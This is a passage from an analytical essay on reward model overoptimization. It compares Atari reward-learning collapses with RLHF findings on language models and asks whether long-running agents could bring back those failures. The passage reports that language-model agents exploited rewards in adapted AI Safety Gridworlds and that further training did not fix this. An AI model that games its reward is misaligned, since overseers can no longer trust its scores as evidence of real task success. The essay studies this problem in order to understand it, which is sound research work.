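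Plotting gold scores against the square root of KL divergence probably doesn't obscure a sudden collapse. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a curve plotted against its square root has much the same shape as one plotted against steps. Averaging could obscure a collapse, because each gold score is a mean over many prompts, whereas each Atari plot follows one run of one game. If a policy went wrong abruptly on different prompts at different times, its average score would still change smoothly.

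### Were the Atari reward models simply too weak?

The Atari results may generalize poorly to other reward models, because they came from small networks trained on at most 6,800 labels. Language-model research partly supports this concern. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Above that number, more data and larger reward models both produced better policies and less overoptimization.

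A weak reward model can't fully explain the collapses, even in Atari. All nine games used the same kind of network and the same number of labels, but only three had collapses. Something about those three games must have mattered too, such as how easily an agent could repeat a near miss.

Larger reward models haven't ended the problem either. Coste and colleagues summarize the 2022 results as showing that overoptimization persists regardless of the size of the reward model or its training set. In their own experiments, conservative ensembles still improved on a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, about as large as the policy it trained. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs continued to disagree about each other's chosen answers as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. If Aouad and colleagues are right about data, each further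 improvement requires many times more labels than the last.

A stronger reward model therefore lets a policy improve for longer before it starts to get worse. But these experiments stop at 4 billion parameters, and when a gold model supplied the labels, it was always larger than the reward models tested. The experiments can't show what happens when a reward model is as capable as the judge it imitates.

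### Do long-running agents restore Atari's conditions?

A language model that works as an agent is in some ways more like an agent that plays Atari games than a model that writes summaries. It takes many actions in a row, each action changes what it sees next, and it may reach situations unlike anything in its training text. If it receives rewards along the way, it could also collect a mistaken reward repeatedly.

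*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of language models with earlier agents. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, simple environments built in 2017 for deep reinforcement learning agents, for language models. The language models also exploited the rewards, and further reinforcement learning didn't correct this. The paper argues that reward hacking follows from optimising an imperfect objective with a capable model, and that better exploration may not be enough to fix it.

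Starting from a pretrained policy evidently does not always prevent this kind of failure. But the gridworlds come with written rewards, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would exploit a reward model learned from preferences, as the Hero agent did. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimization to be worse in long-running agents, but they tested only single answers to single prompts.

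A closer test would be to train a language agent on multi-step tasks, using a frozen reward model that scores every step, and compare it with an agent that receives one score at the end. Many current agents learn from automatic checks instead of a preference model, so even a clear result would apply to only some of them.
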